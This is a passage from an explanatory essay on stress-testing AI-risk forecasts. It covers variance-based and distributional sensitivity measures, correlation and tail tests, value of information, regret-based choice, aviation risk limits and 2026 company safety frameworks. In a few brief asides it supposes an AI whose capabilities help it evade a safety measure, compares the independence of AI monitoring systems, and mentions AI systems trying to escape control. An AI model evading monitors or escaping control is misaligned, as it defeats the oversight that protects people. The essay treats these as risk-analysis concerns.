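$$S^{\text{tot}}_X=\frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid \text{all inputs except }X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

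It is 91% for each system. A large gap between the two indices suggests that one-at-a-time testing will mislead. An input can have a first-order index of exactly zero and still affect the output. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the example $Y=X_1+X_2X_3$, where all three inputs follow bell curves centred on zero. Learning $X_2$ alone doesn't change the expected output.

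Sobol indices depend on the distributions the modeller chose, so an input given too narrow a range gets too small a share of the output variance. The original AI 2027 timelines model used a fixed value for $\alpha$, the rate at which doublings shorten, so $\alpha$ had a Sobol index of zero even though the forecast dates depend heavily on it.

Variance is also a poor summary of some outputs. It is infinite for a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, and an arrival date has no variance if the milestone may never arrive. In both cases a modeller can use a yes-or-no output instead, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2030. Each input's share of the variance also depends on whether the output is measured in dollars or on a log scale. As an invented example, suppose yearly damage is the number of attacks times the damage per attack, and the two are independent and lognormal, with $\sigma$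 equal to 1 and 2 respectively. The number of attacks accounts for 20% of the variance in the logarithm of total damage. On its own it accounts for only about 1% of the variance in dollars, and its interaction with damage per attack accounts for another 62%.

### Borgonovo's delta

Borgonovo's delta avoids variance altogether. It compares the whole distribution of the output before and after learning an input:

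$$\delta_X=\tfrac12\,E_X\!\left[\int \bigl|f_Y(y)-f_{Y\mid X}(y)\bigr|\,dy\right].$$

Here $f_Y$ is the output's probability density and $f_{Y\mid X}$ is its density once $X$ is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Delta is zero if learning $X$ would never change the forecast, and it cannot exceed 1. Switching from dollars to their logarithm does not change delta.

SaferAI computed delta for the four factors in each of its nine cyber models, at each level of AI ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* concludes that all four factors contributed similarly to the spread in total risk, and that no single factor was enough to explain it. A better estimate of, say, the number of attackers would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. This result about the spread is separate from SaferAI's earlier finding that no single factor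 explained the *increase* in risk from AI.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the similarity. First, SaferAI takes all the inputs in a run from one expert, so learning one factor's value also gives information about which expert supplied the others. This probably makes the four deltas more alike than they would be if each factor varied separately. Second, the benchmark score gets no share because it is fixed within each calculation, yet Murray and colleagues thought that errors in measuring AI's abilities could outweigh every other input.

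Delta can also be small for an input that determines whether a disaster happens. In the monitoring example, it is 0.018 for each system, and learning the state of both would give only 0.02. This is because the loss has a 1% chance of occurring, and delta measures how much probability shifts, not how large the loss is. For rare harms, the Sobol indices of the yes-or-no outcome are more informative.

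### Dividing credit between correlated inputs

When inputs are independent, the output's variance splits into separate effects and interactions in only one way. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) notes that this split is no longer unique when inputs are correlated. If attacks are more frequent in scenarios where each does more damage, then learning the frequency tells you something about the damage, and it isn't obvious how much of the variance to attribute to each.

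The Shapley effect settles this with a rule from game theory. Imagine learning the inputs one after another, and credit each with the share of variance that it removes when its turn comes. Then average over every possible order. With $c(u)$ for the share of variance removed by learning a set of inputs $u$, and $d$ inputs in all,

$$Sh_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[c(\text{inputs before } i,\text{ and } i)-c(\text{inputs before } i)\bigr].$$

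With two inputs, this is the average of the first-order and total indices. The table gives the shares for the logarithm of total damage in the example above, now with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs.

| Measure | Number of attacks | Damage per attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, if independent | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| First-order Sobol | 57% | 89% | 146% |
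| Total Sobol | 11% | 43% | 54% |
| Shapley | 34% | 66% | 100% |

The first-order indices count the shared part twice, once for each input. The total indices leave it out for both inputs, because they measure what an input adds when the other is already known. The Shapley effects divide it equally between the inputs, and *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that they divide interactions equally too. The Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%.

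Equal division is a convention, though, and it can assign a share of the variance to an input that has no effect on the output. Iooss and Prieur consider an output that equals $X_1$ and doesn't depend on $X_2$. If the two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the Shapley effect of $X_2$ is $\rho^2/2$, which is 32% of the variance when $\rho$ is 0.8. Measuring $X_2$ would help a forecaster predict the output, but a policy that changed $X_2$ without changing $X_1$ wouldn't change the output. A funder therefore shouldn't use Shapley effects to choose what to fix. A Shapley effect near zero is easier to interpret, since it means the input contributes almost nothing to the variance, whether by itself, through interactions or through correlation.

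Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. Thirty-three inputs form 8.6 billion subsets, so software samples orderings of the inputs at random. For slow models, Iooss and Prieur suggest fitting a fast approximation to a few hundred runs of the model and analysing the approximation instead. In one of their tests, an approximation built from 200 runs gave accurate shares, but accuracy fell rapidly with fewer runs.

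### Rerunning with other correlations

Sensitivity shares are calculated under one joint distribution. To find out whether that distribution matters, a modeller has to replace it. The easiest way is to keep every marginal distribution and rerun the model with a copula at several correlations. For the same two lognormal inputs:

| Correlation | Mean, as a multiple of the median | Chance that damage exceeds 100 times the median |
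|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 12 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 74 | 5.8% |

The median total is the same in every row, but the mean varies by a factor of 16. A modeller who tested only the median would miss the effect of correlation.

When a model has many inputs, varying all their correlations together through a single parameter is a bad test. It mostly tests positive correlations. Thirty-three inputs can all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, but they can't all have pairwise correlations below about −0.03, because two inputs that each move opposite to a third must tend to move together. Effects can also cancel if some inputs raise the output and others lower it. It is better to group the inputs that plausibly share a cause and vary each group's correlations separately, using at least one copula that makes extreme values occur together.

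### Adding a common cause

Experts find it hard to say whether a correlation should be 0.3 or 0.5, but they can debate a specific cause that would affect several inputs at once. The modeller adds that cause as a new input, such as whether benchmarks badly understate what AI can do, makes the existing inputs it would affect depend on it, and runs the model with the cause present and then absent.

Nobody needs to know the probability of the cause exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of damage above some limit is 2% if the benchmarks are accurate and 20% if they aren't. The overall chance is 5% when the probability of inaccurate benchmarks is one in six. If 5% is the most a regulator will accept, the regulator only has to judge whether that probability is clearly below one in six. However, a modeller can get nearly any answer by inventing a strong enough cause, or may count the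 same doubt twice if the experts had already allowed for it in their intervals.

### Probability boxes

When nobody can defend a particular pattern of dependence between the inputs, a probability box bounds the chance of exceeding each output level, giving the lowest and highest values that the inputs' marginal distributions allow. It extends the Fréchet bounds from events to quantities.

The upper limit comes from a short argument. If the product of two positive quantities $X$ and $Y$ exceeds $z$, then for any $x$ you pick, either $X$ exceeds $x$ or $Y$ exceeds $z/x$. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their chances, so

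$$P(XY>z)\;\le\;\min_x\bigl[P(X>x)+P(Y>z/x)\bigr].$$

In the damage example, total damage can exceed 100 times its median only if the number of attacks exceeds 6.2 times its median, which has a 3.4% chance, or damage per attack exceeds 16 times its median, which has an 8.2% chance. The chance of total damage above 100 times its median is therefore at most 11.6%, and no other way of splitting the 100 into two factors gives a lower limit. The lower end of the box is practically zero.

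The upper limit is nearly twice the 6.2% that perfect correlation would give. Perfect correlation puts the highest values of both inputs in the same runs, where damage goes far beyond the damage threshold. If those high values are spread over more runs, with each total just above the threshold, more runs exceed it. So a modeller who tests only independence and perfect correlation will miss the worst case.

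Probability boxes can also cover doubt about the marginal distributions, for instance when an expert gives two percentiles but won't choose a shape. Their weakness is that with many inputs the box often runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and most of the dependence patterns it includes are implausible to everyone. A wide box is evidence that the marginals alone don't determine the answer, but not that the worst case is likely.

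### Swapping tails and pooling rules

To test an assumption about the tails, the modeller refits an input with another family of distributions and reruns the model. The old and new distributions should have the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If they match at only two of these, the middle of the distribution may also change. In the earlier comparison of four distributions with the same 10th and 90th percentiles, the beta's median was about three times the others'.

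A quick first check is to cap each input at its 99th percentile. In the damage example, with independent inputs, this lowers the mean from 12 to 9 times the median. A correlation of 0.5 has a much larger effect, raising the mean to 33 times the median, so dependence deserves attention first here. Capping can't show what happens if the true tail is heavier than the modelled one. To test that, the modeller has to attach a heavier tail, and should also widen the intervals to allow for overconfident experts.

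A modeller who has kept the experts' individual answers can try a different pooling rule in a spreadsheet. Froolow's survey shows how much this can change the result. Dropping each expert in turn is also useful, because a single high estimate can determine an arithmetic mean. Similar results under different rules are reassuring about the pooling, but not about the model's other assumptions.

### Replacing the model's structure

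None of these tests can detect a missing equation. In August 2026, AI Futures Project changed its model to reflect that developers must train a new AI before they benefit from better software. The change lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. No distribution over the old model's inputs would have accounted for this requirement.

A modeller can test the structure by replacing one part and keeping the rest. AI Futures Project did this by setting the requirement for an Automated Coder in three ways and running the same simulation with each. A calculation that shares no equations with the model is a stronger test. In December 2025, AI Futures Project noted that the leading AI companies' revenue was around $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. That date is near the model's, but the extrapolation requires the growth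 rate to hold while revenue increases 5,000-fold, and it is far from clear how revenue relates to the exact milestone.

Such a check need not take long. Kwa built and wrote up the eight-input model in about 15 hours. When a rival model disagrees with the original, it helps to break down the difference, as AI Futures Project did for its new model. The modeller should list what the two models share if they agree.

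### Testing on past data

In a backtest, the modeller gives the model only the data that existed at some earlier date and compares its forecasts with what happened next. Kwa couldn't do this for the simpler model, because there was too little automation before 2025.

A rough calculation shows how little one year of data can narrow the forecast. In Kwa's equations, where $f$ is the automated share of research, the logarithm of the odds $f/(1-f)$ rises at a constant rate when effective compute grows exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that the share was 20% at the start of 2025 and that effective compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate. If the share had reached 37.5% a year later, it would pass 99% in late 2031. Kwa's range for January 2026 is 25% to 50%, which would put that date anywhere from late 2045 to spring 2029. The test would be much more informative if companies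 measured the automated share accurately every year.

Forecasters can instead score published predictions as events unfold, but the score depends on which predictions they include. AI Futures Project estimated in spring 2026 that events were moving at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and in August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. Between the two estimates, it removed some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began to score public and internal AI speedups separately. It describes these changes as minor, but readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress without seeing both sets of predictions scored by the same method.

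The scenario was also wrong in ways that a single pace doesn't capture. By mid-2026 China had not merged its AI projects, as far as AI Futures Project could tell, and public concern about AI had grown less than predicted, according to the survey the forecasters had chosen. A good score for the scenario also doesn't test the timelines model's probabilities, which need a separate check. If the model's 80% intervals are sound, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them.

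### Replicating the code

An independent programmer rebuilds the model from its written description and tries to reproduce the published numbers. titotal did part of this for the AI 2027 model and found that the model's code didn't match its written description.

Convergence Analysis found a 21-year mismatch in the Direct Approach. The public website gave a median of 2033, while the public code notebook gave 2054, probably because the two used different inputs.

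Readers can find some errors even without the code. DeepMind's fitted scaling law implied that a language model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, which was supposed to illustrate the law, on about 20. Epoch couldn't obtain the original data, so it recovered the points from a published graph and refitted the law. The new fit was itself sensitive to five outlying points. Leaving them out gave 2,085 for one coefficient, and including them gave 12,529.

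Developers also find mistakes in their own code. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that today's pace of progress was the pace people would achieve without AI. As AI began to contribute more, this shortcut made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early. Epoch AI warns that optimization errors make GATE, its economic model of AI automation, unreliable for some ranges of inputs, and advises users to check for these errors when a result is unintuitive. Replication catches errors of this kind, but it doesn't catch flaws in a model's design if the copy reproduces them.

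### Checks to require

The table lists the checks roughly from quickest to slowest, starting with one that takes an afternoon and ending with one that may take years of waiting. It assumes that the decisionmaker has set a limit in advance, such as a 5% chance of a given harm. The last column names models for which somebody has published the check, at least in part. Epoch AI itself calls the one-at-a-time analysis of the Full Takeoff Model "superficial". A dash means that the main write-ups of the AI Futures Model, Kwa's model and SaferAI's models contain no such result.

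| Check | Question it answers | Output to ask for | Stop relying on the headline number if | Published for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the pooling rule | Does the result depend on how the modeller averaged disagreement? | All individual forecasts, pooled by at least three rules | The rules give results on both sides of the limit | Froolow's survey |
| Vary one input | Which guesses matter most? | Results at each input's 10th and 90th percentiles, with the others resampled | One unmeasured input can carry the result across the limit | AI Futures Model, Kwa's model, Full Takeoff Model, Direct Approach |
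| Swap the tails | Does the result rest on values nobody has observed? | Mean, median and chance of crossing the limit, for two families matched at three percentiles | Changing only the tail reverses the decision | Froolow's survey (dropping extreme answers only) |
| Vary the correlations | Does it matter which inputs are high together? | Results at several correlations for each linked group | A correlation that experts find plausible crosses the limit | Froolow's survey (two patterns only) |
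| Add a common cause | Which shared error would change the decision? | The probability of the cause at which the result crosses the limit | Nobody can argue that the cause is less likely than that | SaferAI's models (benchmark level only) |
| Compute a probability box | What follows from the marginals alone? | Lowest and highest chance of crossing the limit | The box contains the limit and nobody can justify a narrower range | — |
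| Compute Sobol, delta or Shapley shares | Where would research reduce the uncertainty? | Shares for the output that the decision uses, with sampling errors | Most of the spread comes from inputs with no evidence behind them | SaferAI's models (delta) |
| Replace the structure | Do different equations give the same answer? | A rival model's result, with a list of shared inputs and equations | The models disagree across the limit and nobody can explain why | AI Futures Model, Kwa's model, Froolow's race model, Carlsmith's three-premise version |
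| Replicate the code | Does the program match its description? | An outsider's results, built from the written description | The gap exceeds sampling error and remains unexplained | AI 2027 timelines model, Direct Approach (both in part) |
| Test on past data | Would the model have worked before? | Forecasts from an earlier cutoff date, beside the outcomes | Far more than a fifth of outcomes fall outside the 80% intervals | *AI 2027* (the scenario, not its timelines model) |

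## When an unstable probability can still support a decision

Most of the checks above compare a model's result with a limit the decisionmaker sets in advance. When the decision is whether to pay for a safety measure, the limit follows from the measure's cost and how much harm it prevents. A forecast can be off by a factor of ten and still support the right choice, as long as every plausible value lies on the same side of the limit.

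### The probability at which the choice changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a $10 billion safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure prevents $10 billion of expected losses for every percentage point of risk, so it pays for itself when the risk exceeds 1%. Froolow's survey gave 1.6%, 9.6% or 17.3%, depending on how one combines the answers. All three figures are above 1%, so one can decide to buy the measure without settling the dispute about averages and correlation.

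If the measure costs $100 billion, the risk has to exceed 10%. Now 9.6% is too low and 17.3% is high enough. The two figures differ only in how the analyst treats correlation, so the decision turns on that choice. (Someone who prefers the geometric mean of odds would reject the measure either way.)

In general, a measure that costs $c$ and cuts the probability of a loss $L$ by a fraction $r$ is worth buying if that probability satisfies

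$$p>\frac{c}{rL}.$$

The limit is uncertain too, because $r$ and $L$ are estimates. If the cheaper measure cuts the risk by only a twentieth, its limit rises to 2%, and the lowest of the three figures no longer justifies the measure.

The risk and the measure's effect may also be correlated. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and the measure removes 18% of the smaller risk but only 2% of the larger one, perhaps because the abilities that make an AI dangerous also help it evade the measure. In both cases the measure lowers the risk by 0.36 percentage points, which is worth $36 billion. Multiplying the average risk of 10% by the average cut of a tenth would give a full percentage point and overvalue the measure at $100 billion.

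*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly works backwards from a choice. It looks for the highest probability of an AI catastrophe that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, rather than estimating the probability itself.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use existential-risk probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government's restrictions on people's freedom are legitimate only if it gives them reasons they can examine. A forecaster therefore has to justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these can justify the estimates of existential risk from AI.

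Car insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like human extinction caused by AI has ever happened. Past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution offer little guidance on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes replace precedent. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen. But AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which no comparable equations exist.

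That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor examine whether track records could show which forecasters to believe by imagining a perfect forecaster and a second one who is identical except for never going below 1%. They calculate that the perfect forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score. This exaggerates the difficulty, because they have the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a great deal of noise. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under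 either score, and roughly 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. A test of that size is feasible, so forecasts of rare events can be scored. But AI catastrophe has no precedent, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to it, so the objection to relying on track records still stands.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting. These concerns are reasonable. Their argument is weaker when they claim that an unsure forecaster will report the top of the range because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. The forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote,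 and for a yes-or-no event the mean is the probability needed for a decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that if extinction counts as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it justifies drastic action, and a 1% chance of billions of deaths nearly does too. An error in the estimate could therefore lead governments to halt AI development for no good reason. They conclude that governments should reject such restrictions and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects, so most of their argument doesn't apply to timeline or cyber-damage models.

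### What refusing to estimate implies

In the blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander had already defended giving probabilities to one-off events. He argues that "unlikely" expresses the same judgement as a percentage, but less clearly, and that a probability doesn't have to indicate how much evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object to basing policy on these particular numbers.

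Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied more directly in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they want policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Answering either question requires an estimate, even if that estimate is "negligible".

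In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts existential risk at one in a million, gives a disastrous AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those numbers are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The slip helps the argument, because nobody could have caught it if the estimates had been words like "very unlikely".

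A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the simplest objection: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and a good policy should also hold up if the risk is high. A government can't stay neutral on the $10 billion measure. Turning it down makes sense if the risk is below 1% or the measure works less well than its supporters think, and a government that turns it down is relying on some such judgement whether or not it states a probability.

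Narayanan and Kapoor answer this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a defensible value judgement, but it only changes the limit, and a government would still need an estimate. If it required any restriction to be worth ten times its cost, for example, the limit for the $10 billion measure would be 10%, and the decision would again depend on correlation.

Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already includes whatever safety work the forecaster expects, so a policymaker couldn't use a better estimate alone to work out how much a measure would change the risk. One can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody intervenes, but it isn't clear what "no safety work" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers. Survey designers should therefore specify a policy and ask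 for the probability of catastrophe with and without it.

### When to find out more before acting

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends asking two questions even if nobody can estimate the final probability precisely: which evidence would change the assessment, and which interventions would work under a range of conditions. Decision analysts have a formal method for each question.

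The value of information is how much the expected result improves if someone resolves an uncertain input before choosing. Suppose a government is considering a $100 billion measure against a risk that is equally likely to be 2% or 16%. At the average of 9%, the measure would prevent $90 billion of expected losses, so it isn't worth buying. If a study revealed the true risk first, the government would buy the measure only at 16%, where it would prevent $160 billion of expected losses for a net gain of $60 billion. That gain has a 50% chance, so the study is worth up to $30 billion.

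The same study is worth nothing to a government considering the $10 billion measure, because the government should fund that measure at either level of risk. Even an input that accounts for most of a forecast's variance isn't worth studying if no result would change the decision.

An imperfect study is worth less than a perfect one. A study that gave the right answer four times out of five would be worth $16 billion. Delay also lowers a study's value. If waiting for the perfect study meant that the measure removed 8% of the risk instead of 10%, the study would be worth $14 billion. With a fast takeoff, there might be no time to use the results.

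The main objection to this calculation is that it depends on the probabilities in doubt. If the chance that the risk is 16% were one in ten instead of one in two, the perfect study would be worth $6 billion, a fifth as much. The calculation also assumes that someone can obtain the answer. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite months of argument and payments for persuading others, and decisive evidence about loss of control may come only with the catastrophe.

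Some useful evidence is easier to get. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers know remarkably little about how criminals use AI. They want governments to fund research on this, and to count the evidence a policy would produce among its benefits. SaferAI's models use the number of attackers and their chance of success as inputs, so sceptics and modellers would want the same data here.

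### Options that work in many models

Robust decision making starts with the options. An analyst tests each one under many models and combinations of inputs, looks for the conditions in which it does badly, and revises it until it does acceptably in most cases. The approach comes from long-term policy analysis. Its founding text is *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites.

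One common yardstick is regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available under the same conditions. The table shows the regret, in billions of dollars, of doing nothing and of taking either of two hypothetical measures against the $10 trillion catastrophe. The small measure costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, and the large one costs $100 billion and cuts it by a fifth.

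| If the risk is | Do nothing | Small measure | Large measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 9 | 98 |
| 1.6% | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| 9.6% | 92 | 6 | 0 |
| 17.3% | 246 | 83 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 246 | 83 | 98 |

The small measure has the lowest maximum regret, and calculating this required no probabilities for the four rows. But without the 0.1% row, the large measure would have the lowest maximum, at 74 against 83. The strongest objection to the method is that deciding which rows are plausible enough to include takes a rough judgement of probability. The usual defence is that people who can't agree on a probability may still agree on which cases to include.

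Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is stricter than this yardstick because it requires a policy to be helpful even when the risk is negligible. The small measure fails the rule because it loses $9 billion if the risk is 0.1%, even though it gains $163 billion at the other extreme. Policies that satisfy the rule include early warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

For some of the most important choices, no robust option may exist. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly would help society adapt if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting access to such models has the opposite trade-off. They recommend cautiously promoting open releases and being ready to change course. That may be good advice, but it relies on superintelligence being unlikely, or at least far enough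 away for governments to notice it coming.

Much of the later argument concerns how well restrictions work. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so restricting access gains little time. This lowers $r$ in the formula above but doesn't change $p$. Someone who puts the risk at 17% could therefore accept the paper's conclusion about restrictions, even if someone who puts it at 2% rejects it.

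### Numerical limits in aviation

Aircraft makers have used explicit risk limits for decades. In 1982 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began attaching numbers to terms such as "extremely improbable", and in 2024 it standardised the criteria across aircraft systems in its *System Safety Assessments* rule. A failure that could kill several people should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit is one in ten million for a failure that might kill or seriously injure a few people.

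The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from. The overall goal is less than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and gave each an equal share of the risk, which is one in a billion hours. This division is safe however the failures depend on each other, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the shares.

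Dependence between parts matters when a failure requires several of them to break together. The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. By that standard, two AI monitoring systems built on the same language model would count as one safeguard until tests showed that they fail independently.

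The FAA also holds that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. For emergency evacuation equipment, it couldn't define scenarios from which to calculate a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. AI regulators could do the same when a probability box runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

Under the heading "Beware the analogy", OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in discussions around the AI Action Summit stressed how hard it would be to set similar limits for AI. An aircraft designer can test a valve thousands of times and consult the service records of similar valves, but no equivalent record exists of AI systems trying to escape control.

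In the main proposal for AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that companies decide how much risk is too much and use that limit to choose capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. For now, companies would base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because they can measure ability more reliably than risk. This seems sensible, but its weakness is that somebody still has to estimate how much risk comes with a given ability.

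### One model, several verdicts

A regulator who sets a numerical limit also has to specify which output it applies to. As an invented example, suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and the regulator's limit is $50 million. There is a 90% chance that the disaster's yearly probability is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 10%.

| Quantity | Value | Under $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of expected yearly damage | $10 million | Yes |
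| Mean, or overall expected yearly damage | $109 million | No |
| 95th percentile of damage in one year | $0 | Yes |
| 95th percentile of expected yearly damage | $1 billion | No |
| Average damage in the worst 5% of years | $2.2 billion | No |

Banks call the third quantity value at risk and the last one conditional value at risk. Value at risk excludes losses beyond the percentile, so it would stay at zero even if the disaster cost $10 trillion.

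The fourth figure is the kind Murray and colleagues mean when they propose stating, for example, 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A reader could easily mistake it for the damage in a bad year, which is ten times as large in this example.

Correlation can change the 95th percentile of losses without changing the mean. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The mean yearly loss is $1 billion whether or not the disasters share a cause. If they are independent, there is about a 10% chance of at least one, and the 95th percentile is $10 billion. If all ten always happen together, the chance falls to 1% and the 95th percentile falls to zero, but the loss when they happen is $100 billion. A limit on the 95th percentile would therefore favour an industry in which every company relies on the same safeguard.

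The mean is the right quantity for weighing a measure's costs against its benefits. A government that wants to rule out losses society couldn't recover from has reason to add a separate limit on the probability of such a loss.

### Company frameworks and the law in 2026

The European Union and California both refer to AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how developers will manage severe risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. But the Code lets them express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as in percentages and euros. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules, so vaguer rules leave a company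 less exposed to fines.

At the end of 2025, SaferAI researchers reviewed twelve companies' frameworks and found none that stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both probability and severity (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gave a probability, so nobody could compare a risk model's forecast with either figure. For example, xAI's framework would not settle whether a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack was acceptable.

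Numbers were scarce elsewhere too. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI did give a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself, defined as progress equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This threshold measures the speed of progress. No company showed that its capability thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level.

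In April 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues reported in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies still relied on capability thresholds. Many also left out the safety margin that the EU's Code requires for errors in testing, unexpected improvements in AI and safeguards that fail. The frameworks mostly judged each risk separately, with no rule for deciding whether the total was acceptable. Aviation's limits avoid that problem because engineers started with an acceptable total and divided it.

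Regulators could specify the size of the margin. In Froolow's survey, allowing for correlation raised the estimate by a factor of 1.8. If a similar factor were plausible for another model and the limit were 10%, a developer who assumed independence would have to show a risk below about 5.6%. Governments would first have to choose the limit, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) described it as still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.
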